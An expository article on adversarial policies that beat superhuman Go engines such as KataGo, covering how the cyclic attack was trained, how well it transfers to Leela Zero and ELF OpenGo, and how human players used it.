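# Zero-shot transfer of adversarial attacks between superhuman Go engines

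## Go engines and the attack trained against KataGo

A Go engine is a program that plays the board game Go. The best engines overtook the best human players in 2016, and professionals now play against them and use them to analyse games. In 2022 a group of researchers trained another program, which they call an adversary, solely to beat one engine, KataGo. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (Wang, Gleave and colleagues, 2023) reports that the adversary wins nearly all its games against KataGo by getting it to make one huge blunder, yet loses to novices. Without further training, the adversary also won some games against two other engines, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo. This is called zero-shot transfer, because the attack worked against engines it was neither trained against nor adjusted to. People who studied the adversary's games have since beaten several more engines without computer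 help.

### The rules of the game

In Go, two players, Black and White, take turns placing stones on the crossing points of a grid, usually 19 lines by 19. Stones stay where they are placed unless they are captured. The empty points next to a stone along the lines are its liberties. Stones of one colour that touch along the lines form a group and share their liberties. When a player fills a group's last liberty, the whole group comes off the board. One move can therefore remove fifty or more stones and turn a lost game into a won one. The ko rule stops the players from endlessly capturing and recapturing the same stone.

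A group is alive if the opponent cannot capture it even with the best play. A group usually lives by enclosing two separate empty points, called eyes. The opponent would have to fill both eyes to capture it, but a stone placed in either one has no liberties while the other is open. A group that cannot make two eyes is dead unless it first captures one of the groups around it, and the side with more liberties generally wins such a race. Players seldom use moves to remove dead stones, so these often stay on the board until the end of the game.

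A cyclic group is a group of stones that forms a ring around enemy stones, which is rare in normal play. If the group lacks two eyes, the opponent can capture it like any other group, by filling its liberties inside and outside the ring.

A player may pass instead of moving, and two passes in a row end the game. Computer Go mostly uses area scoring, in which players get one point for each intersection their stones occupy or surround. White also gets a bonus, the komi, for moving second (6.5 points in the games of Wang and colleagues). Human players first agree which stones are dead and remove them, or play on if they disagree. Programs need a rule that works without agreement. The Tromp-Taylor rules, a common choice in computer Go, count every stone still on the board as alive and give an empty region to a player only if it touches no stones of the other colour. A dead stone left on the board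 can therefore prevent the opponent from scoring the whole empty region around it. KataGo uses a slightly more lenient version of these rules, which first removes stones inside territory so secure that its owner could pass every turn and still keep it.

### How an engine chooses its moves

The modern engines descend from AlphaGo, a DeepMind program that beat the champion Lee Sedol four games to one in March 2016. According to *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026), AlphaGo learned in part from 30 million positions from expert human games. Its successor, AlphaGo Zero, needed no human games. *Mastering Chess and Shogi by Self-Play with a General Reinforcement Learning Algorithm* (Silver, Hubert and colleagues, 2017) extended the method to other games under the name AlphaZero. KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo all follow that design.

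An AlphaZero-style engine combines a neural network with a search. Given a board position $s$, the network, with parameters $\theta$, computes two outputs:

$$(\mathbf{p}, v) = f_\theta(s)$$

The policy output $\mathbf{p}$ assigns a probability to every legal move. The value output $v$ estimates the result of the game, from −1 for a certain loss to +1 for a certain win. The best networks can play at the level of a weak professional using the policy output alone.

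The search makes them much stronger. Monte Carlo tree search builds a tree of possible continuations, one position at a time. It starts at the current position, walks down the tree, adds one new position at the end of the walk and asks the network to evaluate it. At each step of the walk it takes the move $c$ with the highest score, which in KataGo, as Wu (2019) sets out in *Accelerating Self-Play Learning in Go*, is

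$$\mathrm{PUCT}(c) = V(c) + c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}\,P(c)\,\frac{\sqrt{\sum_{c'} N(c')}}{1+N(c)}$$

Here $V(c)$ is the average value of the positions the search has examined after move $c$, $P(c)$ is the probability the policy output assigns to $c$, and $N(c)$ is the number of times the search has tried $c$. The constant $c_{\mathrm{PUCT}}$ is 1.1. The first term favours moves that have led to high-value positions, and the second favours moves that have a high policy probability but that the search has seldom tried. When the search stops, the engine plays the move it has examined most, or picks one at random with a strong bias towards that move.

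The number of positions the search examines before each move is the number of visits (called rollouts in ELF OpenGo). One visit means no search. More visits make an engine stronger, but by the formula they help least when the policy gives the crucial move a very low probability. Suppose that one move looks nearly certain to win, while the move the game depends on has a policy probability of one in a thousand. KataGo gives a move it has not yet examined a provisional value about 0.2 below that of the position as a whole, and the second term has to make up the difference before the search examines the move. With Wu's constants this takes about 35,000 visits. For a move with a probability of one in a hundred it takes about 500. Even when the search reaches the right move, it scores the positions that follow with the same value output. If that output is wrong about a whole family of positions,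 averaging more of them repeats the mistake until the search runs deep enough to reach positions the network judges correctly.

The network learns from self-play, that is, from games in which the engine plays both sides. AlphaZero starts from random play. After each game it adjusts the network to reduce the loss

$$l = (z - v)^2 - \boldsymbol{\pi}^{\top}\log\mathbf{p} + c\,\lVert\theta\rVert^2$$

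where $z$ is the actual result of the game and $\boldsymbol{\pi}$ is the share of visits that the search gave to each move. The first term pulls the value output towards the true result. The second pulls the policy output towards the choices of the search, which are usually better than those of the network alone, and the last keeps the parameters small. A better network makes for a better search, and this in turn gives the network better examples to imitate. The training data, however, consist only of positions that arise when the engine plays against itself. Some random noise in the choice of moves adds variety, but a kind of position that neither side ever steers towards will hardly appear.

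### KataGo, Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

DeepMind did not release its programs. Outside groups had made little progress in copying the first AlphaGo because they lacked the large collection of expert games behind it. Once AlphaGo Zero had shown that an engine could do without such games, open replications followed quickly, as *Reproducibility via Crowdsourced Reverse Engineering* (2019) recounts. Facebook trained ELF OpenGo on 2,000 graphics processors (GPUs) for about two weeks. Leela Zero is a community project whose contributors donate GPU time for training, as *Mobile Networks for Computer Go* (2020) describes. David Wu of the trading firm Jane Street wrote KataGo, which surpassed ELF OpenGo after 19 days on fewer than 30 GPUs, roughly a fiftieth of the computation. Wu achieved this through a series of improvements, such as having the network also predict which player will own each point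 of the board at the end of the game. Volunteers have continued KataGo's training. The network that Wang and colleagues attacked, the strongest with a reliable rating in 2022, had taken more than 15,000 GPU-days to train.

All three engines are reputed to be superhuman, but the evidence is most direct for ELF OpenGo. Searching 80,000 rollouts per move, it won all 20 games against four professionals then ranked 3rd, 5th, 23rd and 30th in the world.

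Wang and colleagues had to estimate KataGo's strength through a chain of comparisons. They used Elo ratings, in which the difference between two players' ratings gives the expected result of a game between them; a 400-point lead corresponds to winning about ten games in eleven. They assumed that ELF OpenGo at 80,000 rollouts would beat the top human, then rated 3,845, at least 90% of the time, and so rated it 4,245. ELF's final network is about 150 points stronger than the one that played the professionals. The original KataGo network is about as strong as ELF's final network, since it won 239 of 400 games against it with equal search. The 2022 KataGo network without search won 27 of 3,200 games against the original network at 1,600 visits. After correcting for the gap between 1,600 and 80,000 visits, they estimated the 2022 network without search at about 2,738, the level of a weak professional.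 This agrees fairly well with rankings on the online server KGS, where KataGo bots without search are among the top hundred European players. With 512 visits the estimate rises to 4,500, over 600 points above the best human, and Wang and colleagues call KataGo superhuman at 128 visits or more.

The chain starts from an assumed win rate of at least 90%, but a record of 20 wins out of 20 supports only 83% at the usual 95% confidence. The difference is little more than 100 rating points, so KataGo at 512 visits would still keep a wide margin. The chain also makes the more basic assumption that an engine which beats a stronger opponent also beats a weaker one, which is false for the adversary.

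The evidence for Leela Zero's strength comes from games against other engines. In Wu's rating matches, its last networks rated well above ELF OpenGo. At 40,000 visits, the setting Wang and colleagues used, Leela Zero also won most of its games against the 2022 KataGo network at 128 visits.

### How Wang and colleagues trained the adversary

The engine under attack is called the victim. Wang and colleagues let their attack run the victim's network on any position and read its outputs, but not use its weights, the numbers set by training. The paper calls this gray-box access, and anyone who can run a copy of an engine has it. They also assumed that the victim stays fixed, as a downloaded engine does. In the game itself, the adversary can only place stones or pass.

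They chose KataGo because they expected it to be hard to exploit. Their method reuses most of KataGo's training program but changes the opponent, the search and the order of training.

The adversary trains by playing against the frozen victim, instead of against a copy of itself as in self-play. The researchers trained it only on the turns where it was the adversary's move, since they wanted it to beat the victim, not imitate it. They started the adversary's network from random values because they had no access to the victim's weights. This also made training more likely to find odd weaknesses and less likely to simply produce another good Go player. The adversary's network has 6 blocks of layers, compared with 40 in the 2022 KataGo network, and one evaluation takes about a fiftieth as much computation.

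The attack changes how the search models the opponent's replies. An ordinary engine predicts these with its own policy output, which would mislead an adversary because its opponent plays quite differently. In the new search, called Adversarial MCTS, the adversary picks its own moves in the tree by the usual formula, but on the victim's turns it draws a move from the policy output of the victim's network. When it averages values, it leaves out positions where the victim is to move, except finished games. This models a victim without search perfectly but underestimates one that searches. A more exact variant runs the victim's full search at each of the victim's turns in the tree. This multiplies the computation by the victim's number of visits, so the researchers used it only for side experiments.

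A network that starts from random values loses every game against a strong engine and learns little from them, so the researchers built a curriculum. The KataGo project publishes the networks it saved during training, and the adversary that eventually beat the 2022 network began against a very early one that played without search. Whenever the adversary's win rate passed 50%, the researchers replaced the victim with a later network. Once the adversary reached the 2022 network, they raised the victim's visits to 2, 4, 8 and so on up to 131,072, and required a win rate of 75% before each step. The full curriculum has 28 stages.

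The researchers tracked computation as well as win rate. With enough computation, anyone could train an engine stronger than KataGo and win that way, but they would not have counted this as an attack. They wanted an opponent that could beat the victim with little computation and for a specific reason. Such an opponent also helps estimate the victim's exploitability, which in game theory is how much the best possible opponent gains against a fixed player, compared with perfect play by both sides. Nobody can compute this figure for Go, but any adversary's results give a lower bound.

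### The passing exploit and the objection to it

The first adversary wins by getting KataGo to pass too early. It secures one corner of the board, lets KataGo take the rest, and then scatters a few weak stones through KataGo's area. A human would consider these stones dead and KataGo far ahead. KataGo passes, and the adversary ends the game by passing too. Under Tromp-Taylor scoring, the adversary gets the points for its corner, but neither player gets points for the large empty regions around the scattered stones, because those regions touch both colours.

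The attack worked in 1,047 of 1,048 games against KataGo without search, and training it used 0.13% as much computation as training KataGo. In a separate sample of 250 games, KataGo passed and lost 247 times. Its value output was above 99.5% after its last move in each of those games. On average, the network predicted a win by 134.5 points, but KataGo lost by about 86.

Many Go players were unimpressed. Several argued on the forum LessWrong, in the discussion under *Adversarial policies beat professional level Go AIs*, that KataGo had won these games by any rules that people use and that the attack exploited a scoring technicality. One of the researchers replied that KataGo had trained under the same family of rules, with the rule set as one of the network's inputs. KataGo would also have lost under the softer version of the rules used in its training, because the territory in these games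 was not secure enough for the dead stones to be removed. Some critics checked the definitions and withdrew the objection. Gleave, McLean and colleagues (2023) add in *Even Superhuman Go AIs Have Surprising Failure Modes* that KataGo has no built-in knowledge of how people play, so its safety under human rules is largely luck.

A second objection in the same discussion has held up better. Wu tried to reproduce the result and found that even a tiny amount of search stopped KataGo from passing. When Wang and colleagues repeated their own tests with settings closer to match play, the adversary's win rate fell to 15% against KataGo at 8 visits. The win rate recovered to 88% when the adversary simulated KataGo's full search, but at 32 visits or more the adversary could not exploit KataGo at all. Because people normally run KataGo with hundreds or thousands of visits, the passing exploit has almost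 no practical importance, although it is a real fault in the policy output.

The researchers then removed this weakness by hand with a patch that forbids KataGo to pass while it has a legal move outside its own fully secure territory. The first adversary lost all 1,000 games against the patched version. The patched version is otherwise about as strong as the original, winning 461 of 1,000 games against it at 2,048 visits. According to the *Pass attack* page of the paper's website, the patch was meant to keep new adversaries from getting stuck on the same trick. The researchers repeated the whole training against the patched KataGo, and this second run produced the original cyclic adversary.

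The adversary developed its strategy gradually. Kellin Pelrine, an expert player on the team, reviewed games from each stage of training. The early wins followed no pattern a person could see. After about 220 million training steps, the adversary had a recognisable method of letting KataGo build one huge group with few liberties and surrounding it with stones that KataGo could capture but did not need to. Only some of these groups were rings at first, but most were from about 270 million steps. The adversary still struggled against any victim that used search until nearly 500 million steps, when it began to set traps further in advance.

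### A cyclic game, move by move

*Game analysis*, another page of the same website, follows a typical game. The patched KataGo plays Black with 1,600 visits per move, and a nearly finished version of the adversary plays White with 600.

White's opening is poor. By move 9 KataGo estimates its chance of winning at above 90%, and a strong human in its place would also have a large advantage. At move 20 White starts to build a small square of four stones in the upper left quarter of the board. These stones would normally be judged dead, and they appear in game after game. Elsewhere White stays close to the edges and leaves the centre to Black. Pelrine suspects that this helps later, because KataGo is so strong in the centre that it can safely ignore individual moves there, and does.

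From move 74 White uses the dead stones, which Black has begun to surround. Over more than a hundred moves, White slowly surrounds Black's stones in turn. White's small group ends up in the middle, with a ring of Black stones around it and more White stones outside. The ring is a closed loop that isn't connected to any other Black stones.

Up to move 189, Black can still rescue the ring with a simple move and win by a wide margin. Pelrine thinks someone with only a few months of experience might find it. KataGo plays elsewhere, White closes the trap, and Black then has no defence. White wins by 83.5 points after another 109 moves. According to Wu, KataGo makes this mistake because networks of this kind count a ring's liberties more than once and so rate the ring as far safer than it is.

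In many games, KataGo's estimated chance of winning stays above 99% until about a move before the capture. In others it swings widely. In one such game in *Game analysis*, played against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the estimate is 91% at move 248, under 1% at move 250, over 99% at move 254, under 1% at move 266, 99% at move 268 and under 1% again at move 272. The adversary, whose estimates change much more slowly over the same moves, captures the ring at move 273.

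### Results against KataGo

Wang and colleagues tested the finished adversary, always at 600 visits, against the 2022 KataGo network at several levels of search.

| KataGo's setting | Games | Adversary's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| No search, with the patch | 1,048 | 100% |
| No search, without the patch | 1,000 | 100% |
| 4,096 visits, with the patch | 1,052 | 95.7% |
| 4,096 visits, without the patch | 1,000 | 97.3% |
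| 1 million visits, without the patch | 50 | 82% |
| 10 million visits, without the patch | 50 | 72% |

The patch has a flaw of its own. In some standoffs, whoever moves first loses stones, and a player who may not pass has to move. An earlier adversary learned to win this way, but only against the patched version. In the rows without the patch, the cyclic adversary does as well or better, so its wins do not depend on the patch.

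The last two rows contain few games. For 36 wins in 50, the 95% confidence interval runs from about 58% to 84%, so the 72% win rate is only a rough estimate, although it is fairly safe to say that the adversary wins more often than not. Ten million visits is also an extreme setting. It takes over an hour per move on good consumer hardware and is more than a hundred times the number ELF OpenGo used against the professionals.

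More search helps the victim somewhat. The researchers took ten positions in which KataGo, at 1,600 visits, had missed its last chance to win, and reran it with more visits. At 500,000 visits it found a winning move in eight of them. However, the fully trained adversary requires KataGo to see the capture coming from further ahead. In a sample of the adversary's wins against KataGo at 10 million visits, KataGo's last chance to win came on average 8.4 moves before the capture, compared with 6.4 when an older version of the adversary played KataGo at low search. The researchers also took five positions from games KataGo had lost at 1 million visits and gave it a billion visits for each. It chose a losing move in all five.

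Other details also link the wins to the ring. The adversary can play on smaller boards, but it builds its ring only on boards of 12 lines or more, and those are the boards on which it wins. In the sample games on the page *Cyclic attack* against KataGo at 10 million visits, it wins by between 89.5 and 167.5 points and loses twice, by 127.5 and 282.5. It gives away most of the board to make one capture, so it has nothing left if the capture fails. Giving the adversary more than 600 visits of its own did not raise its win rate and may have lowered it.

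Training the cyclic adversary took about 2,223 GPU-days, or 14.0% of a low estimate of the computation used to train KataGo. Most of this was spent on the last stages of the curriculum, where each of the victim's moves takes a lot of computation. The adversary needed less than 2% as many training games as KataGo. A version from earlier in the training, at 7.6% of KataGo's computation, already won 94% of its games against the patched engine at 4,096 visits. The full training run was still far beyond a hobbyist's means and used over a hundred times as much computation as the passing exploit. KataGo's developers began adding cyclic positions to its training in December 2022, but Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs be adversarially robust?*, still trained new cyclic adversaries that beat the later versions.

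### Games against amateurs

The cyclic adversary is still not a good Go player. According to the page *Human games*, Tony Wang, a team member and Go novice, played it twice and won by 36.5 and 65.5 points. He also played the first adversary, which relies on passing, and won by more than 250 points both times. The team put the cyclic adversary on the KGS server for a month, where it played over 2,300 games against the public and settled at a rank of about 17 kyu. Amateur ranks run from around 30 kyu for complete beginners up to 1 kyu, followed by the dan grades, so 17 kyu is the level of someone still learning the basics.

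The comparison is not entirely fair, because the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict its opponents' moves in these games, and people do not play like KataGo. Wang and colleagues doubt that a better model of its opponents would have changed much, since the attack transfers poorly even to some other versions of KataGo, but they have not tested this. The adversary's weak openings would still be a handicap against an opponent who notices the trap.

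The adversary beats KataGo, KataGo beats professionals, and a novice beats the adversary. These results are non-transitive, so no rating that gives each player a single number can represent them. The adversary, at 17-kyu strength, cannot beat Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo by ordinary play. If it wins even a few games against them, the most likely reason is that they make the same kind of mistake as KataGo.

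## What zero-shot transfer means and how much was measured

An attack transfers zero-shot only if the engine it is tried on played no part in producing it. Let $A_S$ be the adversary trained against a source engine $S$, and let $w(A_S, T)$ be the probability that it wins a game against a target engine $T$. This probability measures zero-shot transfer from $S$ to $T$, provided nobody used $T$ to train $A_S$, adjust its settings or pick it from several candidates.

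The condition about picking matters because a training run saves many versions of an adversary. Trying them all on $T$ and reporting only the best would fit the attack to $T$, even without training against it. Wang and colleagues used a version they had already chosen. According to *Transfer*, a page of the paper's website, the adversary that played Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo had trained for 545 million steps and searched 600 visits per move, as in the main tests against KataGo. It responded to its opponent's moves during each game, but its network stayed the same from one game to the next.

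### Fine-tuned attacks, fresh attacks and shared weaknesses

A fine-tuned attack is one that has been trained further against the new target. Wang and colleagues made one after KataGo's developers added cyclic positions to the engine's training. The original cyclic adversary won none of 400 games against a KataGo network from May 2023 that used search. The researchers then trained it for another 1,155 GPU-days, about half the compute of the original training, and it won 188 of 400 games against the same network at 4,096 visits. The newer network was therefore still beatable, but the original attack's rate of zero-shot transfer to it was zero or close to zero.

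A fresh attack starts from scratch with a new victim. Timbers and colleagues used a method similar to Wang and colleagues' against a private replica of AlphaZero. Their adversary won 90% of games when the replica played without search and 65% when it used 800 visits. Together, the two projects found that two engines can each be exploited, possibly through unrelated weaknesses. Wang and colleagues had no access to the replica, so it is unknown whether their cyclic adversary would beat it.

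Two engines can misjudge the same positions without any attack having transferred between them. Wu set up positions by hand, read off the evaluations of Leela Zero, ELF OpenGo and MiniGo, another open replication of AlphaZero, and found that all three badly misjudge cyclic groups. Such tests skip a difficult part of the attack, which is getting the opponent to build the ring in a real game. A video showed two strong Chinese engines, Golaxy and FineArt, misjudging cyclic positions, but Tony Wang, the Go novice on the research team, wrote that this did not necessarily mean anyone could beat them from an empty board.

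Short summaries of the research tend to merge these kinds of evidence. Gleave and colleagues write that ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero and FineArt have a similar blind spot. *Vision transformer*, another page of the paper's website, lists five engines besides KataGo against which cyclic attacks work: ELF OpenGo, Leela Zero, Sai, Golaxy and FineArt. In their paper, Wang and colleagues report games by the trained adversary against only the first two. The evidence for the other three comes from test positions and human players.

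### What the attacker can use

Attacks also differ in how much access to the target they require. With white-box access, the attacker can read the target's weights and could, for example, use them to initialize the adversary's network. With gray-box access, the attacker sees the network's outputs but not its weights. Wang and colleagues had this level of access to KataGo. With black-box access, the attacker sees only the moves the target plays.

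Wang and colleagues propose training a separate network to predict the victim's moves, so that the adversary could use the predictions in its search. The method needs white-box access if this network starts as a copy of the victim's. If it starts from random values, the attacker would need only the victim's moves, but a huge number of them. Bui and colleagues used tens of millions of time steps to imitate programs for continuous control tasks, and Wang and colleagues expect Go to take even more.

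Wang and colleagues describe zero-shot transfer as an extreme case of a black-box attack, in which the attacker has no access to the target's weights or outputs and no large collection of its games to learn from. They chose this restriction for their experiment. Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo are open source, so the researchers could have trained against both engines just as they did against KataGo. An attacker would face this restriction with an engine that outsiders cannot run, and Wang and colleagues suggest that someone could develop an attack on an open system and then use it on a closed one.

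### The games against Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo

Wang and colleagues ran both engines with their final networks; Leela Zero's dates from February 2021. They gave Leela Zero no time limit and turned off resignation for both engines.

| Target engine | Search per move | Games | Adversary's wins | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero | up to 40,000 visits | 132 | 8 | 6.1% | 2.7% to 11.6% |
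| ELF OpenGo | 80,000 rollouts | 142 | 5 | 3.5% | 1.2% to 8.0% |

The intervals are exact (Clopper-Pearson), as are those Wang and colleagues use for their results against KataGo. They exclude any true win rate that would produce a result at least as high as the one observed less than 2.5% of the time, or a result at least as low less than 2.5% of the time.

The samples are large enough to rule out a win rate of practically zero. If the adversary's true win rate against ELF OpenGo were one in a thousand, the chance of it winning five or more of 142 games would be less than one in a million. If it were one in a hundred, the chance would be about 1.5%. The samples also show conclusively that the attack works far worse here than against KataGo, where the adversary won 97.3% of its games at 4,096 visits.

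The samples are too small for finer comparisons. Leela Zero lost more often than ELF OpenGo, but if the two true rates were equal, a gap this wide would still appear about a third of the time. The rate against Leela Zero could be 3% or 11%, a big difference to anyone trying to use the attack. Measuring a rate of about 5% to within one percentage point would take roughly 1,800 games per engine. The intervals also assume that the games were independent and that the results did not influence when the researchers stopped. If many of the games followed nearly the same course, the uncertainty is larger than the table shows. Tseng and colleagues later found that the same adversary won only 2.5% of its games against an engine with a transformer, a different type of neural network.

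### Whether the two engines were superhuman

ELF OpenGo earned its 20 wins against professionals with a weaker network than the one used here. Wang and colleagues also checked both engines against the 2022 KataGo network at 128 visits, the lowest level they call superhuman, and each won most of its games.

The check adds little for ELF OpenGo, because the researchers had derived KataGo's rating from ELF's. It matters more for Leela Zero, which lacks ELF's record against professionals. Ratings rise roughly in proportion to the logarithm of the number of visits, so the researchers' estimates for KataGo at 8 visits (3,063) and 512 visits (4,500) imply a rating of about 4,020 at 128 visits, less than 200 points above the best human at the time. An engine that wins most of its games against this opponent is probably superhuman too, but the check does not show that it is superhuman by a wide margin.

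Both targets searched far more positions than KataGo did in the main tests. The extra search probably explains little of the drop in the adversary's win rate, since the adversary still won 82% of its games when KataGo used a million visits. Visits are not strictly comparable between engines, but the difference in results is very large.

### A search that predicts the wrong opponent

In these games, the adversary's search still used KataGo's network to predict the opponent's replies, a handicap it did not have against KataGo itself. Whenever Leela Zero played a move that KataGo would not have played, the search had been based on the wrong continuation. Tony Wang explained on LessWrong that modelling the other engines accurately would have taken a lot of extra software engineering.

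Games against KataGo give some idea of how a wrong prediction can hurt the adversary. Even in these games, the predictions in the adversary's usual search are slightly inaccurate, because it ignores KataGo's own search. Pelrine examined ten games that the adversary had lost to KataGo at 1,600 visits. In all ten, it had built a ring, or a ring with one stone missing. In four, it could have captured the ring immediately or on its next turn, but let KataGo save it. Some of these mistakes occurred because the adversary's search predicted that KataGo would not defend.

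A second sample supports this. The adversary lost nine of 50 games against KataGo at 1 million visits, after holding a winning position in five of the nine. When the researchers gave it these five positions again, with a search that also simulated some of KataGo's search, it found the right move in all five. Ten simulated visits were enough in two of the positions, while the hardest took 100,000.

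The adversary probably predicts a different engine much less accurately than it predicts KataGo with search, so some of its losses to Leela Zero and ELF OpenGo may have the same cause, though it is hard to say how many. The adversary's own network had also trained only on games against KataGo, and predicting replies better would not change what it had learned about where to play. Tony Wang was not sure that accurate modelling would help. Putting the target's network into the search would also require gray-box access and would adjust the attack to the target, so any extra wins would not count as zero-shot transfer.

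### Do such low rates count as transfer?

In February 2023, the results set off an argument on LessWrong, under a post now called *There are (probably) no superhuman Go AIs*. The post explained the research to general readers, and its original title described Go as "un-solved". One commenter called this misleading, writing that the adversary did not transfer very well to Leela Zero, so the problem seemed to be specific to one program and was little evidence about Go itself.

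Another participant answered that a refutation of one chess opening does not work against other openings either, and that most winning ideas depend on the situation. That may be a fair defence of the attack as game preparation, but it does not show whether other engines have the same weakness.

Tony Wang replied for the team that even a 3.5% win rate is far too high for a player as weak as the adversary. A player who won 3.5% of games against the top-ranked human would rank among the world's best 250, yet the adversary had lost to Wang, a weak amateur. He also argued that the adversary won its games against both engines with the cyclic attack.

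The commenter's objection treats a low win rate as a sign that the target lacks the weakness. But a cyclic attack has to succeed at several stages, and the win rate is the product of their probabilities:

$$w(A_S,T) = P(\text{ring}) \times P(\text{missed} \mid \text{ring}) \times P(\text{capture} \mid \text{missed})$$

Here "ring" means that the adversary gets the target to build a ring that it can threaten, "missed" means that the target passes up its last chance to save the ring, and "capture" means that the adversary then takes the ring and wins. Against KataGo at 4,096 visits, the product of the three probabilities is 97.3%, so each must be at least that high. Against Leela Zero the product is 6.1%, which many different combinations could produce. Leela Zero might build a ring in every game and save it 94% of the time, in which case it would largely lack KataGo's weakness. Or it might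 build a ring in only one game in ten and always miss its last chance to save it, while the adversary fails at four captures in ten. In that case Leela Zero's weakness would be as bad as KataGo's, but the adversary would be poor at exploiting it.

The published win rates cannot distinguish between these cases. Wu's test positions support the second, since Leela Zero misjudged the rings when someone set them up for it. Wu also suggests that engines may happen to prefer different moves, which could make rings easier or harder to build against them. He thinks a more important reason for the gap is that the adversary had trained against KataGo and never against the other two engines.

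Tony Wang's argument from playing strength depends on how often an ordinary player of the adversary's level would beat these engines. Wang and colleagues report no control match, such as an ordinary 17-kyu program against Leela Zero, so this baseline has to come from general knowledge of the game. They note that even the best human players almost never beat these systems. For the argument to work, the adversary only has to win more often than ordinary players who are still learning the basics, rather than professionals, and such beginners have a negligible chance against an engine that beats professionals.

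A very weak program might still win occasionally through a quirk of the engine or the scoring. The closest thing to a control is Wang and colleagues' test of several simple hand-written strategies against KataGo. One strategy, which plays random moves as near to the edge of the board as it can, won 45% of its games as White against KataGo without search, although such wins usually depended on White's komi. None of the strategies worked well once KataGo used at least four visits. A similar accident is hard to imagine at 40,000 visits, though these tests did not include Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo.

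The scores of two games are also evidence against a scoring quirk. *Transfer* shows two of the eight wins against Leela Zero, by 354.5 points as Black and 367.5 as White. A Go board has 361 points and White's komi was 6.5, so these are exactly the margins of a player who owns the entire board. The passing exploit could not produce them, because it leaves large areas that count for neither side. Leela Zero had no stones left on the board in either game. Resignation was switched off, and the games lasted 625 and 778 moves. After losing the ring, Leela Zero probably lost the rest of its stones because a value output trained only to predict the winner gives little guidance once every move looks lost.

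These two games were not chosen at random, and their final scores do not prove that the collapse began with a ring. The evidence for that, in these games and in the other eleven wins, is the team's own reading of the games. This reading matters because an amateur-level program that beat Leela Zero in some unrelated way would have exposed a flaw in Leela Zero, but not one it shares with KataGo.

The commenter accepted the reply and withdrew the claim about other engines, adding that the weakness seemed to affect nearly all the top Go programs. The commenter cited the win rates, the misjudged positions in the video, and Pelrine's win by hand, using the same attack, against Leela Zero searching 100,000 visits per move. The commenter was right to withdraw the claim as far as the weakness is concerned, but the trained adversary itself is still a specialist against KataGo and loses more than nine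 games in ten to either of the other engines. Wu expects that an adversary trained against Leela Zero or ELF OpenGo would win consistently, but that would be a new attack, and Wang and colleagues did not try it.

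## Transfer of the strategy by human players

A person can try an attack on a new engine by replaying a fixed sequence of moves, running a trained program, or applying their own understanding of the strategy. All three methods rely on the new engine behaving like the old one, but to very different degrees.

Replaying one of the adversary's wins move for move works only if the new engine gives the same replies as KataGo. That can happen in a short sequence with few good replies, such as the "flying dagger", a complicated pattern of opening moves in a corner. The flying dagger was a known weakness of earlier engines, and according to *Vision transformer* KataGo trained on hand-made positions to remove it. A cyclic game is much longer. In the typical game described earlier, KataGo had made over 90 moves before it missed its last chance to save the ring. Engines choose their moves partly at random,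 so even KataGo would be unlikely to repeat them all.

The trained adversary can respond to unexpected moves, but it learned its responses only in games against KataGo. It won just 6.1% of its games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo. The strategy can be described without specifying particular moves. The player gets the engine to build a ring around some of the player's stones, then surrounds the ring and captures it. One strong human player using this strategy had far more success against Leela Zero than the program did.

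Wang and colleagues stress that the adversary found a strategy people can learn and act on, not just a special series of moves. A participant in the online argument about the results suggested that anything a person can use is likely to be a strategy of this kind, because nobody can memorise a dense tree of winning variations. A player who prepares with a computer therefore has to learn something more general and work out how to apply it during the game.

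### Pelrine's games

Kellin Pelrine, the team's Go expert and a strong amateur player, learned the attack by studying the adversary's game records and played without computer help. PC Gamer's *A human has beat an AI in possibly the most complex board* quotes Pelrine as calling the plan "not completely trivial" but not "super-difficult" to learn.

The game records showed players how to get from an empty board to a ring that the engine would lose. Knowledge of the flaw alone had not provided this. In *Kellin Pelrine Beats AI*, a forum thread that RobertJasiek started, KataGo's author David Wu recalls testing other engines on ring positions in about 2020 or 2021, when the weakness first came to light. Yet Wang and colleagues know of nobody who exploited it before they did.

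Pelrine's largest set of games was against JBXKata005, a customised KataGo that someone outside the team ran on the KGS server. The bot was ranked 9 dan and was the strongest available there at the time. Pelrine won 14 of 15 games (93%, with a 95% interval from 68% to almost 100%). According to *Human games*, Pelrine also captured the ring in the remaining game, but the bot had enough points elsewhere to win.

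Pelrine then beat the same bot after giving it handicaps of three, five and nine extra stones on the board at the start. Wang and colleagues estimate that a human professional given nine stones would win virtually every game against any opponent, human or machine, so ordinary good play cannot explain Pelrine's nine-stone win. A poster on the Chinese video site Bilibili also appears to have beaten several versions of KataGo after giving them nine stones.

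Pelrine also beat KataGo at 100,000 visits. KataGo was using a network that Wu had recently trained for a tournament and that should be at least as strong as the 2022 network. These results show that a person can use the program's attack. They provide little evidence about whether the attack transfers between engines, because JBXKata005 is a form of KataGo, the engine the adversary trained against.

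The games against Leela Zero do test that step. Pelrine won six of nine at 4,096 visits. With so few games, the true win rate could be anywhere from about 30% to 93%, but it is almost certainly higher than the program's 6.1%. A player with that chance in each game would win six or more out of nine about four times in a million. The comparison somewhat favors Pelrine, because the program faced Leela Zero at up to 40,000 visits. Pelrine also beat Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, so the strategy can work against more search than the program faced. *Human games* does not give the number of attempts at that setting, so the win rate there is unknown.

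### A human attack on Leela Zero

Wang and colleagues describe the human version of the attack in three steps. The attacker first sets up a small group and lets the engine surround it, or lures it into doing so, which creates the ring. The attacker then surrounds the ring from outside, and finally makes the capture certain before the engine defends. Throughout, the attacker must hold enough of the rest of the board for the capture to decide the game. JBXKata005's one win came in a game where the attacker failed to do this.

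In the game against Leela Zero at 100,000 visits, Pelrine played White. By move 61 the small inner group was in place, right of centre in the upper part of the board. After move 95 Pelrine chose a risky move that helped to surround Black's ring over a safer one that connected White's stones. Pelrine had completed the encirclement by move 156. Leela Zero could still have saved the ring by capturing one of the white groups around it, but did not do so in time. Pelrine captured the ring, and Leela Zero resigned at move 199.

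Wang and colleagues annotate three more of Pelrine's games in the same way. The steps recur, but at different points in the game and in different parts of the board.

| Opponent | Inner group or outline of the ring | Ring surrounded | Engine resigns |
|---|---|---|---|
| Leela Zero, 100,000 visits | Move 61 | Move 156 | Move 199 |
| KataGo, 100,000 visits | Move 36 | Move 122 | Move 210 |
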